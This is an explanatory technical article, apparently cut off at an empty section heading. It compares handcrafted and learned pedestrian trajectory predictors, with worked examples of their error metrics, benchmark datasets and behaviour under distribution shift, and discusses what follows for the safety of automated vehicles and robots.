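# Learned and handcrafted pedestrian trajectory predictors in unfamiliar places, and what follows for the safety of automated vehicles and social robots

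## The prediction task and what counts as an unfamiliar place

Trajectory prediction means estimating where people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds from where they have been over the last few. Automated cars and mobile robots do this with a program called a trajectory predictor and plan their own movements around its forecasts. Some predictors follow handcrafted rules, such as assuming that everyone keeps walking at their current speed and in their current direction. Others are neural networks trained on recordings of real movement. Those recordings come from particular streets on particular days, and the car or robot usually has to work somewhere else. Whether the forecasts remain good enough there is a safety question, and it differs between the two kinds of predictor.

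### Why a machine needs forecasts

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. By the time it reaches a crossing, a pedestrian it detected on the kerb may be in the road, and a car that planned using only people's current positions would steer around places they had already left. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives two ordinary cases in which the right move depends on what someone else is about to do: a driver waits for a pedestrian to clear the crosswalk before turning, and another pulls out only once an oncoming car has turned off.

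Robots that move among people have the same need. Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, treat anticipation as a precondition of safe planning for both cars and robots. Cars can do more harm because they are heavier and faster, while service robots often have little computing power on board. Pedestrians are hard for either to predict because they can change speed and direction without warning, as Zhang and Berger (2023) point out in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Deep Learning Methods for Urban Scenarios*. Pedestrians also make up 23% of road deaths worldwide, according to World Health Organization figures cited in the same paper.

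The predictor is in the middle of a chain of software components. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain in detail. First, perception software finds objects in camera images and lidar (laser scanner) returns, and links the detections over time into a track for each object. The predictor extends each track into the future, often using a map. The planner then chooses the machine's path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. Some systems pass along a grid of occupied cells instead of separate tracks, but trajectories are the usual interface.

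The predictor sits between perception and planning, so perception errors affect its forecasts, and its own errors affect the plan. People also react to the car's movements, so each new forecast starts from a scene that the car has helped to make. Most benchmarks leave out these effects. Wang and colleagues complain that benchmark designers usually supply clean tracks and score the forecasts against a recording, which is an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the machine acts on the forecasts and the tester observes what happens.

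### Positions in, positions out

Zhang and Berger state the task for pedestrians as follows. Person $i$ has the position $X^i_t = (x^i_t, y^i_t)$ at time step $t$, usually in metres on a flat plan of the ground. The predictor receives the positions of all $n$ people in the scene for steps $1$ to $T_{obs}$, together with any other information $I$, such as the layout of the surroundings. It returns estimated positions for the steps after that, up to $T_{pred}$:

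$$\hat{Y}^{i}_{T_{obs}+1:T_{pred}} = f\left(X^{1}_{1:T_{obs}}, \dots, X^{n}_{1:T_{obs}},\, I\right)$$

Pedestrian predictors usually take 3.2 seconds of a person's past positions and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. Positions are 0.4 seconds apart, so the input has eight positions and the output has twelve. A person walking at 1.25 metres per second covers 6 metres during the forecast, enough to cross two lanes of a narrow street.

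Settings for road vehicles vary more. The Waymo benchmark provides one second of history and requires a forecast of the next eight seconds, at ten positions per second. The Argoverse 2 benchmark provides five seconds and requires a forecast of six, at the same rate. The nuScenes benchmark provides two seconds and requires a forecast of six, at two positions per second. Researchers must cut the histories to a common length and resample them before they can run a predictor built for one of these benchmarks on another.

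A predictor may return one trajectory or several. At a fork in a path, a network that must return only one can predict a route between the left and right branches that no real walker would take, which Zhang and Berger call an "average behavior". Many predictors therefore return $K$ trajectories with a probability for each. Waymo's main challenge requires six per road user, according to *MotionLM* (2023).

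Predictors fall into two families, handcrafted and learned, according to what goes inside $f$. Korbmacher and Tordeux (2021) compare them in *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods*. A handcrafted predictor consists of rules or equations with a few parameters, most of which have a physical meaning, such as the gap a person likes to keep, so an engineer can read and change them. The simplest handcrafted predictor is the constant velocity model, in which each person keeps their present speed and direction. The social force model adds a pull towards a goal and a push away from other people and obstacles. For a learned predictor, the designer chooses the form of a neural network, and training on many recorded trajectories sets its parameters, which have no ready physical meaning. Some approaches can belong to either family. Rudenko and colleagues describe a group of methods that assume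 people plan a route to a goal, which are handcrafted if a person specifies the walker's preferences and learned if an algorithm estimates them from data.

### Scoring a forecast

Two distances do most of the scoring. Let $s_t$ be the true position at step $t$ of the forecast, $\hat{s}_t$ the predicted one, and $T$ the number of predicted steps. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two over the whole forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

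$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T \rVert$$

Testers then average each over everyone in the test data. For a predictor that returns $K$ forecasts, they usually report the error of the closest one and ignore the rest. This is the best-of-K score:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_t - s_t \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k}\ \lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_T - s_T \rVert$$

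Suppose a pedestrian walks straight ahead at half a metre per step, and a predictor returns three forecasts of three steps each.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True path | (0.5, 0) | (1.0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | | |
| Forecast A, veers off at the end | (0.5, 0) | (1.0, 0) | (1.5, 0.6) | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| Forecast B, runs alongside | (0.5, 0.3) | (1.0, 0.3) | (1.5, 0.3) | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
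| Forecast C, turns back | (−0.5, 0) | (−1.0, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |

The minFDE is 0.3 metres, from forecast B, and the minADE is 0.2 metres, from forecast A. Forecast C affects neither score, even if the predictor assigned it the highest probability.

Papers define minADE differently. The formula above follows Ettinger and colleagues, who take the lowest average error of any forecast. Wang and colleagues instead report the average error of the forecast with the best endpoint, which gives a minADE of 0.3 metres for the same three forecasts. A reader who compares minADE values from two papers should check that both used the same definition and the same $K$.

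### The recordings behind the results

A handful of datasets recur throughout the research, and most claims about unfamiliar places amount to training on one and testing on another.

| Dataset | Where | How | Amount | Forecast length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | Zurich | Fixed camera | 25 minutes, 650 tracks | 4.8 s |
| UCY | Nicosia, Cyprus | Fixed camera | 16.5 minutes, over 700 tracks | 4.8 s |
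| Stanford Drone | Stanford campus, California | Hovering drone | 9 hours, about 19,000 tracks | 4.8 s |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | Self-driving cars | 763 hours, 250,000 scenarios | 6 s |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | Self-driving cars | 574 hours, over 100,000 scenes | 8 s |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | Two instrumented cars | 5.5 hours, 1,000 scenes | 6 s |

Researchers nearly always use ETH and UCY together, though the two datasets total only about 40 minutes of video. *OpenTraj*, a comparison of pedestrian datasets (Amirian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), traces UCY to work on crowd simulation. The ETH recordings come from work on tracking people in video, and neither dataset was originally made to test anything related to automated vehicles. ETH has two scenes and UCY has three, and people marked the pedestrians' positions by hand in both. The Stanford Drone Dataset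 shows eight campus scenes from directly above, where pedestrians mix with cyclists, skateboarders, cars and buses.

Movement is harder to forecast in some of these scenes than in others. *Quantifying the Complexity of Standard Benchmarking Datasets for Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction* (2020) ranks scenes by how varied their trajectories are. It places the ETH scene outside a hotel low, UCY's Zara street scene in the middle, and the Stanford scene known as "deathcircle" high. Amirian and colleagues' separate measurements agree with this order.

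The road datasets are far larger, and their makers selected what to include. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) built *Argoverse 2* from the logs of a self-driving fleet in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington. They scored each track for interest, based partly on the type of road user, its motion and the complexity of the surrounding map, and kept those with high scores. Ettinger and colleagues searched much more driving for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters. For their standard test, they favoured road users who do not move in a straight line at constant speed. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded *nuScenes* with two small electric cars, each carrying six cameras, five radars and a lidar, and picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand.

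Selecting scenarios this way makes sense for a benchmark, since most driving is uneventful. But it biases any comparison against the constant velocity model, because it removes much of the simple motion that model predicts well. The way the road datasets are split matters even more for unfamiliar places. Wilson and colleagues divided their scenarios into training and test sets at random, so both sets come from the same six cities. The standard Argoverse 2 test therefore measures performance in familiar places, however hard the individual scenes are.

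### What makes a place unfamiliar

Training fits a predictor to a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ of past movements $X$ and the future movements $Y$ that follow them. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between the training data and the place where the predictor is used. Researchers call data out-of-distribution when it comes from conditions that differ systematically from those of the training data. The shift can be in $P(X)$, so that the predictor receives inputs unlike any it was trained on, or in $P(Y \mid X)$, so that people move differently after a familiar-looking input. A shift in $P(Y \mid X)$ is harder to detect because the inputs look ordinary.

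The most obvious kind of unfamiliarity is a new place with its own geometry. One older driving dataset, released by Lyft, covers a single 10 km stretch of road, according to Wilson and colleagues. For a predictor trained only on that dataset, every junction off that stretch is new.

A new population or traffic culture can change how people and vehicles move even where the layout looks the same. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, so drivers cross oncoming traffic when they turn left in Boston and when they turn right in Singapore. The mix of road users also varies. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit, and they suspect, without testing it at that point, that learned pedestrian behaviour might not carry over either.

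Crowd density can change within one site, such as between a quiet morning and a busy lunchtime. UCY includes scenes of differing density partly for this reason. As a crowd grows, people swerve and slow more to avoid collisions, which makes their paths harder to forecast, but Amirian and colleagues add that a very dense crowd can flow so evenly that prediction becomes easier. Both cases are unfamiliar to a predictor trained on sparse scenes.

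A new sensor or frame rate changes the data even if people behave the same way. Ettinger and colleagues produced the Waymo tracks with an offline system that smooths each track using the whole recording, including later frames. A car on the road has no future frames to use, and its live tracks are noisier than the ones its predictor may have learned from. Frame rate changes the distance between recorded positions. A person walking at 1.25 metres per second moves 50 cm between positions in a pedestrian dataset but 12.5 cm in Argoverse 2. A network trained on the pedestrian dataset with displacements per step as input would treat the person in Argoverse 2 as a very slow walker.

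Unlike the other kinds of unfamiliarity, rare behaviour needs no change of place. Vehicles mostly drive straight at a steady speed, and a motorcyclist weaving through traffic or a pedestrian stepping out mid-block may appear only a few times in a large recording. Strictly speaking, such cases belong to the training distribution, but the predictor was trained on so few of them that the effect can be much the same as that of an unfamiliar place.

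In practice these changes occur together. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a test suite of nuScenes, drone recordings of a German roundabout and drone recordings of Chinese motorways, chosen for their contrasting roads and driving cultures. Going from nuScenes to either of the others changes the layout, the drivers and the camera's point of view at once. If a predictor's error doubled, we could not tell from that increase alone which change caused it.

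A rise in a learned predictor's error at a new site doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused it, since the movement there might simply be harder to predict, as it is at the deathcircle compared with the hotel. The constant velocity model can help distinguish these explanations, even for someone who doesn't plan to deploy it. It has no training site, so if its error also rises at the new site, the movement there is harder to predict or the tracks are noisier. If only the learned predictor's error rises, it is more likely that its training has not carried over.

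## Handcrafted predictors and the assumptions they make

A handcrafted predictor has no training site, but it makes assumptions about how people move that may not hold in a new place. The simplest model needs only a person's last two positions. The most elaborate models also need a map, a list of likely destinations or the direction each pedestrian is looking. Each addition covers behaviour that simpler models miss, but also adds something else that can be wrong.

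### Constant velocity

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, build the whole forecast from a person's latest displacement. If $p_t$ is the current position and $p_{t-1}$ the one before it, the forecast for $k$ steps ahead is

$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = p_t + k\,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

There are no parameters to set. The assumption of straight, steady walking fails when people stop, turn or change speed.

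If a person walks at 1.3 metres per second and positions are 0.4 seconds apart, the model moves them 0.52 metres per step, or 6.24 metres over the usual 4.8-second prediction period. The errors below depend on how the person actually moves.

| What the person does | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking | 0 m | 0 m |
| Turns 20 degrees at once, at the same speed | 1.17 m | 2.17 m |
| Walks on for 2.4 seconds, then stops | 0.91 m | 3.12 m |
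| Stops at once | 3.38 m | 6.24 m |

After an immediate stop, the error grows by 0.52 metres at each of the twelve steps, so the average error is 6.5 × 0.52, or 3.38 metres. After the turn, the true and predicted paths are two equal sides of a narrow triangle, and the gap between their ends is 2 × 6.24 × sin 10°, or 2.17 metres, which is enough to be the difference between a person being on the pavement and being in a traffic lane.

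The model forecasts that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will stay there. If they set off at 1.3 metres per second, the final error is 6.24 metres, the same as when a walking pedestrian stops. Failing to predict a start gives a car no warning, whereas failing to predict a stop makes it brake unnecessarily.

Sensor noise also directly affects the forecast. If the latest position is 5 cm off, the predicted end point is 65 cm off, because the starting point adds 5 cm and repeating the faulty displacement twelve times adds another 60 cm. With ten positions per second instead of 2.5, the program repeats the displacement 48 times, and the same 5 cm error moves the end point by 2.45 metres. An engineer who uses this rule with a faster sensor has to measure velocity over a longer interval, or the forecasts will get worse.

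Assuming constant acceleration instead of constant velocity makes predictions less accurate over a horizon of nearly five seconds, because people who are speeding up rarely keep doing so for that long. On the ETH and UCY scenes, Schöller and colleagues measured an average ADE of 0.84 metres for a constant acceleration model and 0.39 metres for a constant velocity model.

The same team made a version that returns several forecasts. Each forecast keeps the person's speed but rotates their direction by a random angle, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. Twenty such forecasts form a fan, and someone walking in a gentle curve usually ends up near one of them, but none of the forecasts allows for a walking person to stop, because the speed never changes.

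Robot designers still use the basic rule. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) applies it to people walking in straight lines and uses a separate formula for people walking in circles, which requires the centre, radius and turning rate of each circle. Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *Winding Through*, use the basic rule on a robot that balances on a ball. They accept that the rule leaves out cooperation between walkers, which can cause a robot to freeze in a crowd, and they model the interaction in the planner instead.

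### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter reduces the noise problem. It keeps a running estimate of position and velocity, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and corrects both whenever a measurement arrives. Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, give a complete version for cars, and the same equations work for pedestrians. The state is $X = (x, v_x, y, v_y)$, and $P$ is the covariance matrix that holds its uncertainty. Each cycle begins with a prediction:

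$$X \leftarrow AX \qquad\qquad P \leftarrow APA^{\top} + Q$$

Here $A$ moves the position forward by velocity times the time step, and $Q$ adds uncertainty because the velocity may have changed. The filter then compares the prediction with the measured position $Z$ and moves part of the way towards it:

$$K = PH^{\top}(HPH^{\top} + R)^{-1} \qquad X \leftarrow X + K(Z - HX) \qquad P \leftarrow P - KHP$$

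The matrix $H$ selects the two position entries from the state, and $R$ describes the sensor's noise. When the sensor is noisy, $R$ is large and the gain $K$ is small, so one bad measurement shifts the estimate only slightly. To forecast, the program repeats the prediction step without new measurements.

The filter still centres its forecast on a straight line at constant speed, but it improves on the simple rule by smoothing the starting velocity and adding a region of uncertainty that widens with time. If the random acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² in each 0.4-second step and the filter starts with a perfect estimate, the standard deviation of the position along each axis is 0.24 metres after 1.2 seconds and 1.9 metres after 4.8 seconds. By then, the pedestrian who stops at once is 6.24 metres from the centre of the forecast, more than three standard deviations away. With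 those settings, the filter gives an error that large a probability of roughly one in a thousand, even though stopping is ordinary behaviour at a kerb.

The choice of $Q$ and $R$ therefore matters. According to *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021), engineers normally try different noise values and keep those that do best on some measure of fit. Mercat and colleagues fitted theirs to recordings from two US motorways. On test data from the same roads, the predicted uncertainty matched the overall spread of the real errors well, although 71% of the five-second forecasts ended more than 2 metres from the vehicle's true position. The predicted uncertainty may not match the real errors on a city street, where their spread is different.

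Engineers can also run several filters at once, for example one each for constant velocity, constant acceleration and constant turning, and give more weight to whichever best fits the latest measurements. *Pedestrian Path Prediction with Recursive Bayesian Filters* (2013) compares such combinations with single filters on people crossing, stopping, turning and starting, at horizons below two seconds. Combined filters still have difficulty predicting stops at the kerb, because the weights shift only after the person has begun to slow down. *Will the Pedestrian Cross?* compares a single filter and a combined one with two models that also use features of the person's motion in the camera image. The filters were about as accurate as these models when pedestrians walked steadily, but less accurate when pedestrians stopped.

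### The social force model

Neither constant velocity nor a Kalman filter takes account of anyone else in the scene. In 1995, Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed treating a pedestrian's motives as if they were forces. They wanted to reproduce crowd patterns, such as the lanes that form when two streams of people meet, for use in town planning. Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2008), in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*, write the acceleration of person $i$ as

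$$\frac{d\vec{v}_i}{dt} = \frac{v^0_i\,\vec{e}_i - \vec{v}_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i}\vec{f}_{ij} + \sum_{b}\vec{f}_{ib} + \text{noise}$$

The first term pulls the current velocity $\vec{v}_i$ towards the desired speed $v^0_i$ in the direction $\vec{e}_i$ of the goal, over a relaxation time $\tau$. The sums are pushes away from other people $j$ and obstacles $b$. In the simplest version, the push from another person at distance $d_{ij}$ is

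$$\vec{f}_{ij} = A\,e^{(R_i + R_j - d_{ij})/B}\;\vec{n}_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are body radii, $\vec{n}_{ij}$ points from $j$ to $i$, $A$ sets the strength and $B$ sets how far the push reaches. A further factor weakens the effect of people behind.

For a pedestrian who is walking at 1.0 m/s, wants to walk at 1.3 m/s and has a relaxation time of 0.5 seconds, the goal term is (1.3 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 0.6 m/s². If nobody is nearby, a program using steps of 0.1 seconds raises the speed to 1.06 m/s, moves the pedestrian and calculates again.

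If a person stands still one metre straight ahead of the pedestrian, the repulsion with Helbing and Molnár's constants is 0.25 m/s², so the pedestrian still speeds up, at 0.35 m/s². At half a metre the repulsion is 1.32 m/s² and the pedestrian brakes. The repulsion points straight backwards, so the pedestrian doesn't step aside until the two are slightly out of line or the noise term moves one of them.

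Helbing and Molnár chose an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s, a relaxation time of 0.5 seconds and a 200-degree field of view, and they halved the influence of people outside that view. They describe the values as compatible with empirical data. Johansson and colleagues instead fitted the constants to overhead video from Budapest and Stuttgart of people near escalators, shoppers in a mall and students in a crossing experiment. They simulated one pedestrian at a time for 1.5 seconds while moving everyone else along the recorded paths, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the constants with the smallest error.

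The fit determined the constants only loosely, because many combinations of $A$ and $B$ did almost equally well in each video. The simplest version ended with $A = 0.42 \pm 0.26$ and $B = 1.65 \pm 1.01$. These values can imply very different behaviour from Helbing and Molnár's. If each person has a radius of 0.3 metres, someone standing 3 metres ahead produces a repulsion of about 0.1 m/s² with the fitted constants and about 0.0003 m/s² with theirs.

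The test was also easier than real prediction because Johansson and colleagues set each pedestrian's goal to the end of their recorded track and the desired speed to their highest recorded speed, neither of which a robot can know in advance. The error, as a fraction of the distance walked, was 0.66 for straight extrapolation, 0.60 for the simplest force and 0.39 for a version that takes both people's velocities into account. Some of the improvement over extrapolation may come from knowing the goal.

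Korbmacher and Tordeux count readable parameters among the advantages of handcrafted models. Kretz, Lohmiller and Sukennik, who work for a traffic software company, disagree about the social force model in *Some Indications on how to Calibrate the Social Force Model* (2018). They write that most of its parameters have no immediate interpretation, and that one parameter can affect several aspects of walking while one aspect depends on several parameters. An engineer who wants simulated pedestrians to keep 20 cm further apart therefore can't simply add 20 cm to one parameter. Setting the values also takes a lot of judgement. In *Sub-Goal Social Force Model for Collective Pedestrian Motion Under Vehicle Influence* (2021), which adds a repulsive force from cars, the researchers first adjusted every value by hand while watching simulated pedestrians, then refined some of them on recorded data.

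Repulsion constants calibrated in one place, such as a shopping mall in Budapest, can be wrong in another, such as a railway station in Mumbai. Johansson and colleagues warn that calibrations should move between places "only with care", for reasons that include differences in body size, age, luggage, alcohol, phone use, cultural habits and the purpose of the trip.

### Velocity obstacles

Social force models use forces to determine a person's acceleration. Korbmacher and Tordeux question whether this suits pedestrians, who have little inertia and can change velocity almost instantly. Velocity-obstacle models instead choose the new velocity directly, by ruling out velocities that lead to a collision.

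Let $A$ and $B$ be the shapes of two people, with positions measured from the centre of $A$. The velocity obstacle is the set of velocities of $A$ relative to $B$ that cause a collision within a time $t$:

$$VO^{t}_{A|B} = \{\, v \;:\; s\,v \in B \oplus (-A)\ \text{for some}\ 0 < s \le t \,\}$$

For two circular bodies, $B \oplus (-A)$ is a circle around $B$ whose radius is the sum of the two radii. The set of velocities is then a cone with its tip cut off. The calculation assumes that $B$ keeps a constant velocity, so the model still relies on the simplest handcrafted rule.

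In the original version, each person treats the others as passive and does all the avoiding. When two such people meet, both swerve, both find the way clear and both swing back. Reciprocal versions prevent this by sharing the work. The widely used form called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) finds the smallest change $u$ in relative velocity that leaves the cone, and requires $A$ to make a share $\alpha$ of it:

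$$ORCA^{t}_{A|B} = \{\, v \;:\; (v - (v_A + \alpha u)) \cdot n \ge 0 \,\}$$

Here $v_A$ is $A$'s current velocity and $n$ is the direction out of the cone. Each neighbour gives one such half-plane of permitted velocities. The program picks the velocity closest to the one the person prefers from the region where all the half-planes overlap.

Suppose two people with radii of 0.3 metres walk straight at each other at 1.3 m/s from 6 metres apart. They would touch after about 2.1 seconds. The smallest change in relative velocity that avoids this is 0.26 m/s, almost all of it sideways, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ each person contributes half, or 0.13 m/s. If one of them is reading a phone and contributes nothing, the other's 0.13 m/s still leaves their centres on course to pass within 0.3 metres of each other, so they will collide unless someone corrects in time.

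The forecast for the distracted walker would be only about 27 cm off by then, which barely affects the average displacement error (ADE). Such models assume that people always cooperate, and when someone does not, the mistake can matter far more than one would expect from the displacement error.

The designer normally sets the body size, the time $t$ and the responsibility share $\alpha$. Some methods estimate other values while they run. Rudenko and colleagues describe one that infers each pedestrian's preferred velocity. They also describe a successor that rates each pedestrian on six personality traits, including shyness and aggressiveness, and uses the ratings to set the model's parameters.

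Designers have made opposite assumptions about who gives way when a pedestrian meets a vehicle. In *FOV-RVO*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad review two earlier models. In PORCA, pedestrians do more of the avoiding the closer they are to a robot scooter. In GAMMA, they always try to avoid vehicles. Zabolotnii and colleagues reject GAMMA's assumption for everyday traffic, since a person crossing on a green light expects the car to stop. Which assumption is right may vary from city to city.

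### Adding goals and maps

The social force model needs a goal before it can calculate anything, and most velocity-obstacle models need a preferred velocity, which usually amounts to the same thing. A common solution is to list the likely destinations at a site, such as doors, crossings and bus stops, and update the probability of each goal $g$ from the person's recent path $X$:

$$P(g \mid X) \propto P(X \mid g)\,P(g)$$

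The weak point of this method is its list of goals. If a new exit opens and nobody adds it to the list, its prior probability $P(g)$ is zero, so its posterior probability stays zero however directly a person walks towards the exit. The predictor then forecasts a path to one of the listed goals. Suppose someone walks straight at 1.3 m/s, and the nearest listed goal is so far away that its direction stays 20 degrees off their path. With a relaxation time of 0.5 seconds and no neighbours, the social force forecast ends 1.9 metres from their true position after 4.8 seconds, while the constant velocity model has no error.

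A map can restrict the options in a similar way. Rudenko and colleagues describe a method that predicts up to ten seconds ahead by moving pedestrians along a network of straight lines down the middle of pavements and crossings, following every branch at a fork. Another gives cyclists five options (straight on, or a turn of 45 or 90 degrees to either side) and removes those that don't fit the road. A third builds in traffic rules, such as permission to cross on green. These methods make useful predictions further ahead when people keep to the layout, but they fail when people leave it, for example by cutting across grass.

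Some methods also use evidence about the person. *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction*, by Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, combines the layout with how critical the situation is and with head orientation, which indicates whether the pedestrian has seen the car. The method uses all three to anticipate a change in the type of motion, so the forecast can allow for a stop even before the pedestrian slows down.

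Rudenko and colleagues note that some map-based models also use knowledge of where people usually walk, learned from earlier recordings of the same place. That part has to be learned again at each new site, even if the rest of the model is handcrafted.

### FOV-RVO, a recent example

Zabolotnii and colleagues built FOV-RVO (field-of-view reciprocal velocity obstacles) for an automated car in Tartu, Estonia. The motion model needs only each pedestrian's current velocity, not a long history of their movement or recorded trajectories for training. It extends the half-planes of ORCA in two ways.

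For the first, the program estimates where each pedestrian is looking. One neural network finds people in the camera image, a second estimates the angle of each head, and the program matches the results to pedestrians detected by the lidar. It then draws a 120-degree cone around the gaze direction to represent the area a person sees with both eyes. If pedestrian A can't see pedestrian B, A's share $\alpha$ of collision avoidance falls from 0.5 to 0, and B's share rises to 1 if B can see A. The model also requires A's next velocity to lie within A's cone, apart from a small allowance for stepping sideways or backwards.

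For the second, the map divides the surroundings into areas where people may walk and areas where they may not, such as roads and crossings when the signal is red. Walking is allowed where the two kinds of area overlap, as at a crosswalk. The model removes velocities that would take a pedestrian into a forbidden area within time $t$. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the pedestrian's current one, subject to a maximum speed, and extends it into a trajectory.

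The team replayed two hours of raw sensor data through the car's full software, so the predictor received imperfect tracks like those it would get on the road. They also tested versions with one or both additions removed.

| Version | ADE | FDE | Forecasts that comply with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA only | 0.991 m | 1.790 m | 95.8% |
| With gaze | 0.963 m | 1.786 m | 95.6% |
| With map | 0.998 m | 1.811 m | 98.4% |
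| With both | 0.973 m | 1.783 m | 97.6% |

The additions barely change the displacement errors. The clearest effect is that fewer forecasts enter forbidden areas, as the map rule requires. The gaze rule could not help much because the cameras covered only 800 of the 8,600 pedestrians. For everyone else, the program assumed that people look where they are going.

The team also paired FOV-RVO with GATraj, a learned predictor, by taking one forecast from each.

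The motion model uses no training data, but the gaze estimate depends on two pre-trained networks, which can also be used in conditions unlike those they were trained on. The team drew the map by hand to a precision of about 10 cm, and each new map format needs its own converter.

The map rule also assumes that pedestrians stay out of areas marked as forbidden, but even in Tartu the sensors often detected them there. Where people routinely cross between junctions, the rule removes the velocities that would take them into the road. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a woman was likewise crossing away from a crosswalk.

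## Learned predictors and what they absorb from the training site

Training adjusts a learned predictor's parameters until its forecasts match recorded pedestrian movement, without anyone writing rules about where people may walk or how they avoid one another. The parameters can therefore capture whatever people regularly did at the recording site. Ordinary training does not separate habits that hold everywhere from those specific to that site.

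### The parts of a learned predictor

Most learned predictors have three parts, which Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, describe in a common notation. A history encoder $\psi$ turns person $i$'s recent positions $X^i$ into a list of numbers $F^i$. An interaction encoder $\xi$ does the same for each pair formed by that person and a neighbour $j$, and the network combines the results, for instance by averaging them over the set of neighbours $N_i$. A decoder $\vartheta$ then produces the future positions:

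$$F^i = \psi(X^i) \qquad \bar{E}^i = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} \xi(X^i, X^j) \qquad \hat{Y}^i = \vartheta(F^i, \bar{E}^i)$$

During training, a program measures how far $\hat{Y}^i$ is from the recorded path, a quantity called the loss. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this with more examples.

Social LSTM (2016) was an early network of this kind. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) takes in positions one at a time and keeps a running memory, and Social LSTM shared the memories of nearby people through a grid. It was deterministic, but researchers soon moved to networks that produce many possible futures, as Dendorfer, Elflein and Leal-Taixé (2021) recount in *MG-GAN*. Social GAN (2018) uses random noise to generate different paths, and is trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish generated paths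 from real ones. Trajectron++ (2020) also turns random draws into different futures, but is trained as a variational autoencoder.

Transformers use attention instead of a running memory. Attention computes how much weight each time step or person should have when the network updates another. Diffusion models, first applied to pedestrians in 2022, turn random noise into a path in many small steps, and flow models are close relatives. Accuracy has improved a great deal on recordings of professional basketball, where models forecast four seconds of play. The best-of-20 average error is 1.65 metres for Social LSTM, according to *OmniTraj* (Gao, Luan and colleagues, 2025), and 0.69 metres for the flow model in *SpecFlow* (Xu, Han and Zhou, 2026).

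### One current design, step by step

*MoFlow* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines a transformer with a flow model to predict pedestrian trajectories in the ETH and UCY scenes.

1. For each of the eight past time steps, the program lists a person's absolute position, their position relative to the latest one, and their velocity. That makes 48 numbers per person.
2. A small network turns these numbers into a feature vector. An attention layer then adjusts each person's vector using the vectors of everyone else in the scene.
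3. The program fills 20 sets of future paths with random noise. Each set contains a path for every person.
4. A transformer takes the noisy paths and the feature vectors and returns a cleaner version of each set, with a score. The program moves each noisy set part of the way towards its cleaner version.
5. The program repeats step 4 until it has taken 100 steps. If the steps are equal, the first covers 1% of the distance to the cleaner version, a step halfway through covers 2%, and the last covers all that remains.

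The team also trained a second network to imitate the result in a single step. It is about 100 times faster, and its minADE on ETH and UCY is 0.21 metres instead of 0.20.

For training, the program mixes the recorded future $Y^1$ with noise $Y^0$ in a random proportion $t$, which gives $Y^t = (1-t)Y^0 + tY^1$. The transformer has to recover $Y^1$ from the mixture and makes 20 guesses, $S_1$ to $S_{20}$, with scores $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_{20}$. The loss for one example is

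$$\lVert S_{j^*} - Y^1 \rVert^2 + \text{CE}(\zeta_{1:20},\, j^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j \lVert S_j - Y^1 \rVert^2$$

The first term pulls only the closest guess towards the recorded path. The second, a cross-entropy, trains the model to score that guess highest. Over many examples, the scores come to reflect how often people in the training scenes took each kind of path.

The loss does not penalise the other 19 guesses in that example for their distance from the recorded path, so they can spread out, but it does not penalise implausible ones either. Dendorfer and colleagues warn of this problem in earlier networks that were also trained on the closest of several forecasts. They describe a second problem at junctions. A single network that turns noise into paths does so continuously, so a small change in the noise gives a small change in the path. If some noise leads to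 a left turn and some to a right turn, noise in between leads to a path between the branches. As a remedy, they train several generators and another network that chooses among them for each scene.

Xu and colleagues build an assumption about motion into their network. The network generates future accelerations, and a fixed calculation turns these into a path, starting from the last observed position and velocity. If the accelerations were zero, the forecast would be essentially that of the constant velocity model. The network therefore has to learn only how people depart from steady walking, but it still learns this from the training scenes.

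### How a ranking reverses

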